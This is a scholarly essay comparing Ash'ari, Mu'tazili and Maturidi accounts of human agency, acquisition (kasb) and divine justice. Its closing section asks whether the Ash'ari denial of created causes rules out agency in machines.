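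Al-Ash'ari says little about the will in the *Luma'*. Binyamin Abrahamov notes in *A re-examination of al-Ash‘arī's theory of kasb according to Kitab al-Luma‛* (1989; published in Turkish as *Kitâbü'l-Lüm'a'ya Göre Eşarî'nin Kesb Teorisinin Yeniden İncelenmesi*, 2011) that al-Ash'ari does not explain where a person's power to will comes from. But al-Ash'ari holds that God wills and creates everything, and that people will nothing unless God wills it, so Abrahamov concludes that God must create the will too. On this view, God also creates a person's feeling of being free.

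The timing of the power was a major point of dispute. The Mu'tazila held that power comes before the act and can be used for either the act or its opposite. Al-Ash'ari replied that a power that came earlier would be gone by the time of the act, since no accident lasts. He compared an act done with a vanished power to a burn from a fire that God has already made cold, or a cut from a sword that God has turned into a reed. He also denied that one power could serve for both raising the hand and keeping it still. Since a power exists only with its act, such a power would make the hand move and rest at the same time.

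It follows that the student could not have kept her hand down at the moment she raised it. Al-Ash'ari accepted this even for belief: "If the unbeliever were capable of believing, he would believe." He softened this by distinguishing being incapable from merely lacking a power. A person whose hand is missing is incapable of raising it, because there is nothing in which the power could exist. The student with her hand on the desk lacks the power to raise it only because she is resting it, and God may give her the power a moment later. An unbeliever is in a similar position to the student, so al-Ash'ari thought God could reasonably command him to believe.

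Thiele explains how someone might be responsible without being able to do otherwise. In several passages, al-Ash'ari connects acts that go against a person's will with weakness and compulsion. Thiele infers that people are responsible for acts that agree with their will. He compares this to John Locke's example of a man who stays in a room because he wants to, without knowing that the door is locked. The comparison helps explain the movement of the hand but is less helpful for the will. In the Ash'ari case God creates the man's wish to stay as well as his staying, whereas in Locke's example nobody else creates that wish.

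Thiele also calls al-Ash'ari a hard determinist. Philosophers usually reserve that label for people who think determinism abolishes responsibility, so it doesn't fit al-Ash'ari very well, since he denied that humans can do otherwise but still held them responsible.

Abrahamov reports that opponents also asked why the whole person should answer for an act if the power over it exists only in a hand. In strict Ash'ari physics, a thief's knowledge and intention are also accidents in particular atoms, those of the heart, so they don't explain why we should blame the whole person. Ash'aris who later accepted a soul distinct from the body had an easier answer, since they could attribute everything the body does to one soul.

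### Did al-Ash'ari think the power does anything?

The definition of acquisition leaves it unclear whether the created power helps bring about the act. Richard Frank argued in *The Structure of Created Causality According to Al-Aš'arî* (1966) that it does. On his reading, God creates a real causal power in the student, and the movement occurs through it. Because the power is an accident of her own being, the causing belongs to her and she is truly the agent. God still creates the act, because he creates the power at the moment it operates. If Frank is right, al-Ash'ari was not a strict occasionalist.

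Abrahamov objects that al-Ash'ari never defines the power as a cause, although he defines acquisition and knew the vocabulary of causes. Al-Ash'ari had reported the view of an earlier theologian, Hisham ibn al-Hakam, that people act only when God creates a cause that stirs them to act. The phrase "in virtue of" in the definition translates the Arabic preposition *bi-*, which can indicate a cause, an instrument, a condition or accompaniment. Abrahamov takes the power to be a condition. A person cannot acquire the raising of a hand without the power to raise it, just as there can be no such power without a hand. He adds that neither al-Ash'ari's followers nor his opponents seem to have known him to believe in causal power.

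Taskin (2023), in *An Occasionalist Reading of Al-Ashʿarī's Theory of Kasb in Kitāb al-Lumaʿ*, agrees with Abrahamov and examines the wording more closely. Al-Ash'ari uses the same expression, "occurs by" (*waqa'a bi*), for so-called natural causes, to which he never attributes causal power. His remark about the cold fire seems to be an example, since he speaks of burning by the heat of a fire without believing that fire burns anything. Taskin also argues that Frank's reading comes close to mere conservationism, the view that God keeps created things in existence while they produce their effects themselves.

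Abrahamov's point about the followers is weaker than it looks. Al-Baqillani, two generations after al-Ash'ari, held that the created power has an effect. Thiele found this view in a late work by al-Baqillani that Abrahamov does not use. But al-Baqillani denied that the power brings the act into existence, so he does not support Frank either. Al-Ash'ari's statement that God is the only true agent of human acts is also hard to reconcile with Frank's reading.

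Abrahamov and Taskin have the better case on the whole. They show that the *Luma'* never clearly states that the power has an effect, although it never explicitly denies this either. Abrahamov finds the earliest explicit denial in al-Juwayni's *Irshad*, more than a century after al-Ash'ari broke with the Mu'tazila.

### What later Ash'aris thought people contribute

Later Ash'aris disagreed about how much acquisition leaves to the person.

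Al-Baqillani was apparently the first Ash'ari to connect acquisition with choice. Thiele explains why al-Baqillani did not simply say that people acquire the acts they will. Willing is itself something people acquire, so if acquiring an act required willing it, each act of will would require another before it. People can also will the impossible. A man who wrongly believes that he can lift a boulder may will to lift it, and he fails because he lacks power, not will.

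In his late *Hidayat al-mustarshidin*, which survives only in part, al-Baqillani gives three accounts of what the created power does:

- It puts the person in a real state of being powerful, which someone with a fever does not have over the shivering.
- It relates to the act as knowledge relates to what a person knows. Knowing that it is raining is a real connection with the rain, but it does not cause the rain or change it.
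- It gives the act an attribute, and God's commands, praise, blame, reward and punishment apply to this attribute and not to the act's bare existence.

On the last account, al-Baqillani could say that God creates the movement while the person is responsible for its moral character. Al-Shahrastani later explained the account by saying that God creates a movement and the person determines whether it is rising, sitting down or praying. Thiele thinks al-Shahrastani was adapting the theory to his own ideas.

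Al-Baqillani's accounts are hard to reconcile. When he compares power with knowledge, he says that the power does not give the act an attribute, but he then says that it does. Thiele suggests that al-Baqillani thought power works differently in different circumstances, although the surviving parts of the book do not explain when it works in each way.

The attribute also brings back the original problem. If the person creates it, God does not create everything, but if God creates it, it is hard to see what the person has contributed.

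Al-Juwayni changed his mind about whether a person's created power affects his acts. In the *Irshad* he denied that it does. Ash'aris had defended this denial by comparing power to knowledge, which has no effect on what is known. Al-Juwayni rejected the comparison in a later creed, *al-'Aqida al-Nizamiyya*. He argued that if a person's power had no more effect on his acts than his knowledge has on what he knows, ordering him to act would be like ordering him to give himself a new colour, and the religious law would make no sense. He now held that the act occurs through the person's power, but that God creates the power and determines what it will do.

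Al-Juwayni compared human action to a slave selling his master's goods with the master's permission. The sale counts as the master's, because it would be invalid without his permission, but the master can still give the slave orders about it and punish him for disobeying them. The comparison gives people a real part in what they do. It also moves al-Juwayni away from occasionalism, since the slave does the selling himself. Al-Shahrastani thought al-Juwayni had borrowed the idea from the philosophers.

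Al-Juwayni's student al-Ghazali did not follow him in this, at least in *Moderation in Belief*, where he presents acquisition as a middle way between compulsion and the Mu'tazili view. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he concludes that God and a human being can both have power over the same act, and that the human power does not cause it.

In *The Revival of the Religious Sciences*, his work on the religious life, al-Ghazali compares choice with involuntary movement. A man who steps onto water sinks whether he wants to or not. If someone brings a needle towards his eye, his eyelids close at once, because he perceives the danger without needing to think. Before he writes, he must judge whether it is a good idea, but once he has judged that it is, the will and the movement follow. He does not produce the judgement, the will or the movement himself, so al-Ghazali concludes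 that he is compelled to choose. Al-Ghazali thinks "acquisition" means this position between fire, which is only compelled, and God, who only chooses.

Fakhr al-Din al-Razi turned a similar idea into a formal argument:

1. A person who is able either to act or to refrain needs something to tip the balance.
2. If the person supplies it by a further act, that act also needs something to tip the balance, and so on without end.
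3. So the series must end in a motive that God creates.
4. Once the power and a decisive motive are both present, the act must follow.

Al-Razi concluded that a human being is compelled in the form of one who chooses. The obvious objection is to step 1. The Mu'tazila of Basra thought that an agent with power can act without anything else determining its choice. Another Mu'tazili, Abu al-Husayn al-Basri (d. 1044), agreed with al-Razi that nobody acts without a motive but did not think this made people less free. He argued that a change of motives will lead an unwilling person to act, but not a person who lacks the ability.

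Al-Razi was unusually frank about the difficulty. He wrote in his commentary on the Qur'an that belief in God pushes people towards believing in compulsion, because otherwise something would happen without a cause. He added that belief in prophets pushes them towards believing in human power, because sending prophets to people who could do nothing would be pointless.

Al-Sanusi (d. 1490), a theologian from Tlemcen in present-day Algeria, returned to a strict position, which students across North and West Africa learned from his short creeds. He defined acquisition as the connection of created power with an act in the same locus, where the power has no effect on the act. He also rejected the compromise that things act through a power God placed in them, which rules out both al-Juwayni's later view and the ordinary belief that God gave fire the power to burn.

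| Theologian | What the created power does | What the person contributes |
|---|---|---|
| Al-Ash'ari | Scholars disagree; he describes no clear effect | The act occurs in the person, with a power over it |
| Al-Baqillani | On one of his accounts, gives the act an attribute | The moral character of the act |
| Al-Juwayni (late) | Brings about the act that God has determined | The act itself, through a power God creates |
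| Al-Ghazali | Relates to the act without causing it | Judgement and choice, which God creates |
| Al-Razi | Makes the act necessary when joined to a decisive motive | Choosing, for motives that come from God |
| Al-Sanusi | Nothing | A locus for the power and the act |

These differences make it risky to speak of a single Ash'ari view of agency. Al-Juwayni's late position is closer to an ordinary belief in causes than to al-Sanusi's creed. But almost all Ash'ari theologians hold that God creates the will, so even the versions that grant people more power do not let them start an action independently of God.

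### Is "acquisition" an empty word?

Critics complained that the doctrine only gave compulsion a new name. If the student's power does nothing, they said, her raised hand is no more hers than a shiver would be. Ibn Taymiyya (d. 1328), a Hanbali theologian from Damascus, quoted a verse that calls three notions unintelligible: al-Ash'ari's acquisition, the "states" of the Mu'tazili Abu Hashim, and the "leap" of al-Nazzam, who thought that a moving body could skip some of the places between its start and its finish. Ibn Taymiyya agreed that God creates human acts, but held that God does so through a human power that has a real effect, just as he makes plants grow through rain.

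Ash'aris had several replies. They could point again to the shiver, since a word that distinguishes deliberate movements from tremors clearly has a meaning. Al-Baqillani meant his comparison with knowledge to show that one thing can have a real connection with another without producing it. Al-Ghazali added an argument against the Mu'tazila. They held that a person has power over an act before performing it, so they already accepted that a power can relate to an act it has not yet produced. He said that Ash'aris needed a name for such a relation and took "acquisition" from the Qur'an.

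These replies show that the word is not meaningless, but they do less to show that acquisition can make someone responsible. A man can know that his neighbour's house is on fire, and his knowledge has a real connection with the fire, but nobody would blame him for the fire because he knows about it. The connection between power and act must therefore differ from the connection between knowledge and its object in some way that matters for blame. Al-Baqillani's moral attribute and al-Juwayni's return to real effects were both attempts to find such a difference. Al-Sanusi, who allowed no effect of any kind, had to rely on God's decision to hold people responsible for acts that occur with a created power.

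This need not be a problem for an Ash'ari. If good and bad depend on God's command, then responsibility can too, and God may attach it to acquired acts and not to involuntary movements such as shivering. But acquisition then only identifies which acts people are responsible for, and Ash'ari ideas about God's justice explain why they are responsible.

### Is it unjust to punish people for acts that God creates?

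The Mu'tazila objected that if God creates wrongdoing, he must be a wrongdoer, and that if he punishes people for it, he punishes them for something he did himself.

In the *Luma'*, al-Ash'ari answers the first accusation by saying that God creates wrongdoing as the wrongdoing of others, not as his own. The wrongdoer is the person the wrong belongs to, just as the one who moves is the person in whom the movement exists. God also creates desires in people without having those desires, and creates lies in them without lying. In Kamarzaman and colleagues' translation, an opponent objects that God creates some movements that nobody acquires, and does so without moving. Al-Ash'ari replies that God could likewise create a wrong that nobody acquires, and it would still belong to the creature in which he created it.

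The comparison with movement is good up to a point. "Moves" applies to the thing in which a movement occurs, so the maker of a movement need not move. But "does wrong" does not seem to work the same way. A man who hypnotises his sister into stealing a necklace has done wrong, even though she is the one who takes it. Al-Ash'ari has to explain why God's case is different, and his explanation depends on his view of what injustice is.

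Later in the *Luma'*, al-Ash'ari argues that God is free to do whatever he does because he is the supreme ruler, with nobody above him to command or forbid anything. People do wrong when they cross a limit that someone has set for them, and nobody has set limits for God. Al-Ghazali argues similarly in *Moderation in Belief* that injustice means interfering with what belongs to someone else or disobeying someone with authority. Everything belongs to God and nobody has authority over him, so he can no more be unjust than a wall can be absent-minded. Whatever God does with his creatures is therefore just, including creating an act in someone and punishing that person for it.

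A critic will say that ownership does not excuse cruelty. Most people think that a man who tortures his own dog for fun wrongs the dog. An Ash'ari can agree that the man acts wrongly, but would say that he never owned the dog outright, because it belonged to God, who forbade him to treat it that way.

This view is consistent but has a serious drawback, since we can no longer infer from God's justice how he will treat people. Ash'aris accepted that God could justly punish the obedient and reward the wicked, but they trusted his word that he would not. The Mu'tazila asked why anyone should believe the promise of a God for whom lying would not be wrong. Ash'aris answered that God cannot lie, because his speech is an eternal attribute that always agrees with his knowledge. Whether or not this answer succeeds, it makes the believer's confidence depend on God's truthfulness rather than his fairness.

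Ash'aris also weakened the link between act and reward. Many held that good deeds are signs of what God has decided to do, as clouds are a sign of rain, and do not earn paradise the way work earns wages. They denied the assumption behind the charge of unjust punishment, that punishment is a return for something the person has brought about. This reply does not easily explain why the Qur'an praises and blames human beings at length, since people do not usually praise or resent clouds.

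Al-Ash'ari also argued against the Mu'tazili idea of justice. Hussain retells the story of al-Ash'ari's debate with his teacher al-Jubba'i about three brothers who die, one as a believer, one as an unbeliever and one as a child. Al-Jubba'i says that the believer is in heaven, the unbeliever is in hell and the child is safe. Al-Ash'ari asks what God would reply if the child complained that with a longer life he too could have been good and entered heaven. Al-Jubba'i answers that God would say he knew the child would grow up to be an unbeliever. Al-Ash'ari then asks why God did not let the unbeliever die as a child, and al-Jubba'i has no answer.

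The story may be a legend. Hussain notes that it resembles the story of Wasil ibn 'Ata' leaving his own teacher. Still, it contains a good argument against the view that God must do what is best for each person. The argument does not affect a Mu'tazili who claims only that God must not punish people for acts that he himself created, because the unbeliever in the story may have freely chosen his unbelief.

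Only God can justify an act by his ownership of those it affects. People hold their property under God's commands, so a master who forces a servant to steal cannot defend himself by saying that he owns the servant. He also cannot defend himself by saying that God created the theft, because under the doctrine of acquisition the master acquired the act of forcing the servant and must answer for it.

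## The Mu'tazili case for human authorship, and the Maturidi middle view

As *Kalām, Humans and AI* explains, the Mu'tazila judged God's acts by the same standards of right and wrong as human acts. They did not think that owning the world would excuse him for punishing people unfairly, so they concluded that people must bring their own acts into being. 'Abd al-Jabbar, a chief judge in the Iranian city of Rayy, defended this conclusion at greatest length, above all in the twenty-volume *al-Mughni*.

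### The argument from justice

1. God is just, so he does nothing wrong.
2. It is wrong to punish someone for an act that someone else produced.
3. God will punish people for their wrongdoing.
4. So God does not produce their wrongdoing, and they produce it themselves.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a man who deliberately strikes someone, who then falls into a coma. The man's choice, the movement of his arm and the coma are all accidents, and each needs a source. If God were the source of all of them, he would be punishing the man for events to which the man had contributed nothing. (The Mu'tazila counted even the coma as the man's doing, as a generated act.)

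The argument assumes that God and the man could not produce the blow together. 'Abd al-Jabbar defended this assumption by holding that only one being can have the power to perform a particular act. In his view, God can prevent a man from raising his hand but cannot perform the very movement that is in the man's power. Al-Ghazali agreed that one event cannot have two makers, but he used the principle to assign every act to God, whereas 'Abd al-Jabbar used it to deny that God has any share in sin.

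Ash'aris rejected step 2 in God's case because they thought nothing he did to his own creatures could be unjust. A Mu'tazili can answer that calling God "just" is then uninformative, since the word would fit him whatever he did. On 'Abd al-Jabbar's view, step 2 also doesn't require God to punish everyone who deserves it. He held that we can know by reason that God will reward the deserving, but that we need revelation to learn that he will punish the guilty, because he could have forgiven them.

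Al-Ash'ari's other reply is that a wrong belongs to the person in whom God creates it. 'Abd al-Jabbar's account of the word "speaker" counts against this. He held that a speaker is whoever makes the speech, wherever the sounds occur. On this account, when God spoke to Moses from a tree, he created sounds in the tree, but the tree was not speaking. If "wrongdoer" works like "speaker", a God who made people's wrongs would be the wrongdoer. The case of the man who hypnotises his sister suggests that it does, and an Ash'ari then has to fall back on God's ownership of the world.

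God's knowledge raises a further difficulty, because if he has always known that a certain man will steal, the man may seem unable to avoid it. Amin, Anjum and Bibi (2026), in *Algorithmic Predestination and Divine Knowledge (`Ilm Allah)*, report the Mu'tazili answer that God knows about the theft because the man will freely commit it, and that this knowledge does not make him do it. Similarly, an astronomer who predicts an eclipse does not cause it. God, unlike the astronomer, cannot be wrong, but being certain of something is still different from causing it. Ash'aris could hardly object, since al-Baqillani had used knowledge as his example of something that does not affect its object.

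### Blame and motive

*The theory of human act according to the Mu'tazilites* (Mahmood and Kamarzaman, 2014) describes the school's teaching that people decide on and create their own acts, and so deserve reward and punishment for them. The paper draws on 'Abd al-Jabbar, who supported this view by observing that nobody asks a tall man why he is tall, an ugly man why his face is ugly or a blind man why he is blind. But it is quite proper to ask a liar why he lied, because lying, unlike being tall, depends on a person's own power.

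An Ash'ari can agree about all these people, because lying is an acquired act and being tall is not. The question "why?" is more interesting, because the liar can give a reason, perhaps that he wanted to avoid a fine, but the tall man cannot. We ask a person for reasons because we think his actions depend on him, and 'Abd al-Jabbar's main argument starts from this dependence.

Suppose a hungry woman believes there is bread in the kitchen. If she is healthy and nothing stops her, she walks there. If she learns that the bread is gone, she stays in her chair. Her height and her neighbour's movements do not change with her motives in this way. 'Abd al-Jabbar inferred that her walking depends on her. He added that it depends on her for its existence, because it begins when, and only when, she has a motive for it.

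The Ash'aris answer, as al-Ghazali did about fire and cotton, that God may have a custom of creating the motive and the walking together.

'Abd al-Jabbar had a reason for taking the human case more seriously than the cotton. He thought that people learn what a maker is from their own acts, and he based his proof of God's existence on this. He argued that our acts need us because they begin to exist, and that bodies must need a maker too because they also began to exist. This proof has no starting point if people never make anything. Ash'aris could do without it because they had their own proof, in which whatever begins to exist needs someone to select its existence over its non-existence.

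The Mu'tazila of Basra counted a sleeper's movements as the sleeper's own acts, which is a problem for the argument from motives. 'Abd al-Jabbar sometimes answered that acts follow an agent's "states", which include more than intentions. This covers sleepers but makes the test less clear, because digestion also varies with a person's state, and few people would call digestion an act.

### Power over opposites

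Like al-Ash'ari, 'Abd al-Jabbar inferred that someone who can walk has an accident of power (*qudra*) that someone who cannot walk lacks. He also used differences in strength as evidence. A porter and a child can both lift things, but the porter has more power.

'Abd al-Jabbar held that power comes before the act, because an act needs power only to come into existence. He also held that the same power can serve for opposite acts. Someone who has the power to move a chair also has the power to keep it still, and someone who has the power to disbelieve also has the power to believe. Otherwise, God would be ordering unbelievers to do what they cannot do, which he thought would be wrong.

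'Abd al-Jabbar held that what he called hindrances prevent an act without removing the power to do it. A man whose legs are tied still has the power to walk, and a scribe who has lost his pen still has the power to write. Someone may also fail to move a stone because a stronger man is holding it in place.

Ash'aris thought it absurd that someone could act with a power that was already gone, but 'Abd al-Jabbar accepted this. He thought that if a man were struck dumb, or even died, at the moment his last word sounded, the word would still be his, because he had the power to say it a moment earlier. This is not so strange, since we also say that a man wrote to his sister even if he died before the letter reached her.

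The Ash'aris objected that a power over opposites would make a hand move and rest at once. This assumes that a power produces everything it is a power to do, which the Mu'tazila denied. A boy with one coin can buy either bread or milk without being able to buy both.

The objection troubled some Mu'tazilis because it raises the question of why one of the two possible acts happens rather than the other. Thiele reports that Abu al-Qasim al-Balkhi (d. 931), the head of the school's Baghdad branch, held that the will causes the act. Abu al-Husayn al-Basri, a student of 'Abd al-Jabbar, argued that power favours neither alternative, so a motive must decide between them. He compared motives to tools. A tailor without a needle cannot sew but still has the ability to sew, and so does a tailor who sees no reason to sew.

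Abu al-Husayn applied the same idea to God. He held that God has the power to do evil, but that his doing it is impossible because he has no motive for evil and is averse to it. This protects God's justice without denying his power. But if God's lack of a motive makes evil impossible for him, a thief's lack of a motive to be honest seems to make honesty impossible for the thief. Abu al-Husayn could appeal to his distinction between unwilling and unable people, which is real but less than 'Abd al-Jabbar wanted.

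### What obligation requires of an agent

'Abd al-Jabbar avoided using the word "human" for a *mukallaf*, because angels are under obligation too. His conditions for being one do different jobs:

- **Ability** makes the act possible. Without it, the command would be unjust.
- **Knowledge** lets the agent recognise the act, tell it apart from others and know when the duty is done. God must supply the knowledge that people need for this, and 'Abd al-Jabbar called it reason (*'aql*).
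- **Will** lets the agent do the act in one way and not another. A man may stand up when a guest comes in to honour the guest or to stretch his legs, and only his will makes the difference.
- **Life** makes ability and knowledge possible. It belongs to the body as a whole and requires a suitable bodily structure.
- **Perception**, such as feeling heat or pain, is the sign by which we recognise life in this world. It is not an act, because someone with healthy eyes cannot help seeing what is in front of them in good light.

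'Abd al-Jabbar distinguished will from desire, and he thought God creates people's desires. A patient may will to take a bitter medicine without desiring it, and a fasting man may desire water without willing to drink it. The fasting man is therefore responsible for what he decides to do about his thirst, but not for the thirst itself.

'Abd al-Jabbar also explained how we can recognise some of these conditions in others. If someone acts, he must have been able to act. If his act is skilful and orderly, he must have knowledge, and if he does it one way when he could have done it another, he must have a will. Al-Ghazali agreed that orderly work comes from someone who knows, but in his example of the dead man's writing hand, the one who knows is God.

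### Are humans "creators" of their acts?

The Mu'tazila disagreed about whether to call people the creators of their acts. *Kalām, Humans and AI* quotes a report by the Shi'i theologian al-Mufid, who would say that human beings "act, originate, invent, produce, and acquire" but not that they create. He wanted to use that word only where the Qur'an uses it. He says that the Baghdad Mu'tazila and the Zaydis agreed with him, while the Mu'tazila of Basra openly called people creators.

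Both sides could cite the Qur'an on whether people may be called creators. The contrast between he who creates and one who does not (16:17) suggests that creating sets God apart, while the description of God as "the best of creators" (23:14) suggests that there are others. The dispute was largely about reverent language, since the Mu'tazilis of Baghdad and Basra agreed that people produce their own acts.

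Amin and colleagues say that 'Abd al-Jabbar called people creators in a derivative sense. He more often said that they bring their acts into existence (*ihdath*), and he used the same expression for God. *Kalām, Humans and AI* uses *ihdath* differently, reserving creation for God and describing human "origination" as the reworking of existing materials. That description fits a pot, which a potter makes from existing clay, but 'Abd al-Jabbar's theory is about acts. The potter brings the movement of his hands into existence, and that movement was not already present in any material.

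'Abd al-Jabbar held that humans, unlike God, are limited in what they can bring into existence and by what means. They cannot make an atom, a colour or a life, but they can produce ten kinds of accident, five with their limbs (motion or position, pressure, composition, sound and pain) and five in the heart (will, aversion, conviction, supposition and reflection). They must use their own bodies to do it, and can affect other things only through some kind of contact.

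Ash'aris objected that this still made the human being a second creator beside God, whatever the Mu'tazila called him. Ibn Battal, an eleventh-century hadith scholar from Muslim Spain, argued that creation must belong to God alone so that nobody becomes his partner. Opponents of the Mu'tazila also quoted a saying attributed to the Prophet that compares believers in free will to the Magians, or Zoroastrians, who were known for believing in a good and an evil creator.

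The comparison with the Zoroastrians is unfair because their evil creator does not owe his power to the good one, while the Mu'tazila held that God gives people all the power they have and can take it back at any time. Similarly, a woman who lends her brother her car is still its only owner. An Ash'ari may reply that God could not lend the power to bring something into existence. If so, the charge that the Mu'tazila accept a second creator depends on the argument from God's power and adds little to it.

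### Does every choice need another choice?

A regress argument threatens the Mu'tazili view more seriously. Suppose a man decides to give up gambling. If he produced this decision freely, he must have chosen to make it, and he must have chosen to make that choice, and so on without end. The series can stop only at a choice he did not produce, and an Ash'ari will say God created it.

'Abd al-Jabbar could answer that the series never starts, because he did not think that acts come from the will. Willing is itself an act, and it usually accompanies people's other acts. The motive that leads a man to stop gambling also leads him to will that he stop, so he does not need an earlier act of will to produce that act of will. 'Abd al-Jabbar pointed out that people can also will what they have no power to bring about, including other people's acts. A father can will his son to study without making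 him do so.

Al-Razi's version of the argument concerns motives, so this answer does not apply to it. 'Abd al-Jabbar defined a motive as knowing, believing or supposing that an act will bring benefit or prevent harm. He held that people form some motives by thinking, but God creates others, such as knowledge that people cannot help having. If motives determined acts, many acts would therefore originate with God.

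'Abd al-Jabbar answered that motives incline people to act but do not force them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports his view that an action requires choice as well as motivation. Thiele explains that the Mu'tazila of Basra thought a strong motive makes an act more reasonable to expect, but that people can also act for no reason. They recognised cases in which a motive is so strong that a person is sure to act on it. Even then, 'Abd al-Jabbar thought some choice remains, because a man running from danger can still choose which way to run.

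He also said that a person who has a strong motive to do something, and no motive against it, will certainly do it if he can. This sounds like determinism. 'Abd al-Jabbar replied that motives can change, but that doesn't settle whether the person could have acted differently with the motives he had. A better reply is that an act can be certain without being necessary. A hungry man with a meal in front of him and no reason to wait will certainly eat it, but he could still leave it. Al-Ghazali drew a similar distinction in the case of the book and the horse.

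Al-Razi would still ask what makes the man eat if his motives leave him able to refuse. The Basrans answer that the man himself does, and that nothing further is needed. Many people find this unsatisfying, but Ash'aris could not easily call it absurd. Al-Ghazali held that God's will can select one of two identical moments for creating the world, and he supported this with his example of the two dates. An Ash'ari can still deny that God leaves this kind of selection to human beings, but the regress alone does not show that he is right.

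### The Maturidi view

The Maturidis agreed with the Ash'aris that God creates every human act, and with the Mu'tazila that people really perform their acts. *Kalām, Humans and AI* quotes a summary of this view in which people are "truly the agents of their actions". Al-Taftazani (d. 1390), who wrote a famous commentary on a Maturidi creed, compared this to owning land. A field belongs both to God, because he created it, and to a farmer, because he has the right to use it.

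The creed of Najm al-Din al-Nasafi (d. 1142), which al-Taftazani explained, uses "ability" in two senses. The first is having sound limbs and the necessary means, which people have before they act. The second is the power by which the act occurs, which exists only at the moment of the act. Obligation requires only the first, so a healthy man with enough money for the journey can have a duty to make the pilgrimage to Mecca while he is still at home. Al-Ash'ari reached nearly the same result by distinguishing between being incapable and merely lacking a power, so the schools are closer here than their terms suggest.

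They disagree more about whether one power can serve for opposite acts. Many Maturidis held that it can, following a view they traced to Abu Hanifa, the eighth-century founder of the Hanafi school of law. On this view, a man who lies uses a power he could have used to tell the truth. Something must then turn the power towards the lie, and later authors called this the particular will (*irada juz'iyya*). They distinguished it from the general capacity to will, which God creates in people and which can go either way.

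Suppose that a woman passes a beggar while she has a coin in her pocket:

1. God has created in her a general capacity to will, along with healthy limbs.
2. She turns her will towards giving the coin. This is her particular will.
3. God, following his custom, creates the power in her hand and the movement that gives the coin.
4. She is responsible for giving the coin because God created the movement in accordance with her choice.

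This raises the question of who produces step 2. If God does, the view hardly differs from the Ash'ari one, but if the woman does, she seems to have created something, which Maturidis did not want to say.

Sadr al-Shari'a (d. 1346), a theologian from Bukhara, tried to avoid both answers. He distinguished bringing an act about from the act that results. The movement of the woman's hand is an existing thing, so God must create it. Her bringing it about is only a relation between her and the movement, and he held that such relations neither exist nor fail to exist in the way things do. She can therefore be the source of her choice without creating anything.

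This is ingenious, and the general idea has some merit. A man who sits down to the left of a wall comes to be on its left without anyone having to make an extra thing called "being on the left". But that relation follows from where the man and the wall are, whereas the woman's choice is supposed to settle whether she gives or keeps the coin. If her choice followed from her character and motives in the same way, it would go back to whatever God had created in her. If it does not follow from anything, she is choosing just as 'Abd al-Jabbar thought people choose, and al-Razi can ask her the same question.

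Ibn al-Humam (d. 1457), a Hanafi scholar in Egypt, proposed an exception to the rule that God creates everything. In his account, God creates a person's movements, desires and inclinations, but the person produces the firm resolve to act. He thought obligation would otherwise make no sense. This view is easier to understand than an unreal relation, but it concedes the Mu'tazili principle for one inner act.

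### A difference of substance or of words?

Maturidis used the word "acquisition" themselves and disagreed about what it meant, so *Kalām, Humans and AI* is too generous when it says that they avoid the ambiguities of the Ash'ari notion. Khalid al-Baghdadi (d. 1827), a Kurdish Sufi and scholar, wrote a treatise on how the Maturidi kind of acquisition differs from the Ash'ari kind.

If a Maturidi says only that God creates the act and the person acquires it, he differs from the Ash'aris mostly in wording. He will call the person an agent and al-Ash'ari will not, but they may agree about everything that happens. The two views are especially close if the Ash'ari follows al-Baqillani in making people responsible for the moral character of their acts. Later writers illustrated al-Baqillani's view with a man who slaps an orphan. The movement is the same whether the man means to correct the child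 or to hurt him, but his purpose makes it a different kind of act.

The particular will makes the disagreement real. An Ash'ari who holds that God creates the will must say that the woman would always give the coin if God had created everything in her exactly as he did, but a Maturidi who accepts the particular will can say that even then she might have kept it. The table compares this later Maturidi view with al-Ash'ari's and 'Abd al-Jabbar's.

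| Question | Al-Ash'ari | Later Maturidis | 'Abd al-Jabbar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who brings the act into existence? | God | God | The person |
| When does the person have the power? | During the act | During the act, though sound limbs and means come before it | Before the act |
| Can one power serve for opposite acts? | No | Yes | Yes |
| Who settles the choice? | God | The person | The person |
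| Is the person an agent? | No, an acquirer | Yes | Yes |

'Abd al-Jabbar and the later Maturidis still disagree about how much the woman does. He thinks she moves her own hand, whereas they think she only chooses and relies on God to move it. On their view, if God broke his custom and didn't move her hand, she would already have done her whole part by choosing.

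## Whether denying created causes rules out machine agency

The shortest Ash'ari argument against machine agency needs no facts about machines:

1. Only God causes anything.
2. So a machine causes nothing.
3. Whatever causes nothing is not an agent.
4. So a machine is not an agent.

If denying created causes rules out machine agency, it rules out human agency too. If God alone causes things, a surgeon is no more an agent than the surgical robot she controls, because neither of them moves the scalpel.

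Writers on AI sometimes overlook that the Ash'ari denial of created causes applies equally to people and machines. The preprint *Artificial Intelligence* states the Ash'ari view that nothing created has causal power, sustains its own existence or can understand. But it then says that human reasoning cannot escape God's sovereignty, "let alone the machines", which suggests that machines have even less power than people. A computer's processing cannot have less power to produce understanding than human reasoning does if human reasoning has none.

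An Arabic article from the University of Diyala in Iraq, Hemin Najm Hamid's *The Ash'ari Theory of Acquisition and the Problem of Action in Artificial Intelligence*, has the same difficulty. Hamid argues that a machine acts only figuratively, as fire burns only figuratively. He relies on al-Razi's formula that God creates an effect *at* its cause and not *by* it. But for a strict Ash'ari the formula also applies to a human hand, and Hamid quotes the eleventh-century Ash'ari al-Bayhaqi as saying that people's acts belong to them figuratively, since God is the real creator of those acts. On that view people and machines both act figuratively. Hamid says people are still answerable for their figurative acts because they have intention and choice. His case against machine agency therefore depends on intention and choice, and the denial of created causes adds nothing to it.

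### Will, choice and knowledge

Al-Ghazali sets out a condition of this kind in the third discussion of the *Incoherence* (*Tahafut al-Falasifa*), although he was arguing about God, not people or devices. The philosophers held that the world follows from God by necessity, as light follows from the sun, but they still called God its agent. Al-Ghazali rejected this use of the word because he defined an agent as someone who produces an act by willing it, with free choice and knowledge of what he wills. By this definition, neither a lamp that gives light nor a man who casts a shadow is "doing" anything. People call such causes agents only because they resemble agents in being causes.

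The philosophers could reply that Arabs say "fire burns" and "a sword cuts" without feeling that they are being poetic. Al-Ghazali answers with the example of a man who throws someone into a fire, where the victim dies. The death depends on both the man, who has a will, and the fire, which has none. People call the man the killer and not the fire, although the fire was nearer to the death and the man only brought the victim and the fire together. Al-Ghazali concludes that "agent" properly applies only to someone with a will.

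This condition can distinguish people from fires without giving people any causal power. It also requires less than the detailed knowledge that Ash'aris demanded of a maker. A woman who crosses a room to open a window knows what she wants, so by al-Ghazali's definition she can be an agent even if God creates every step.

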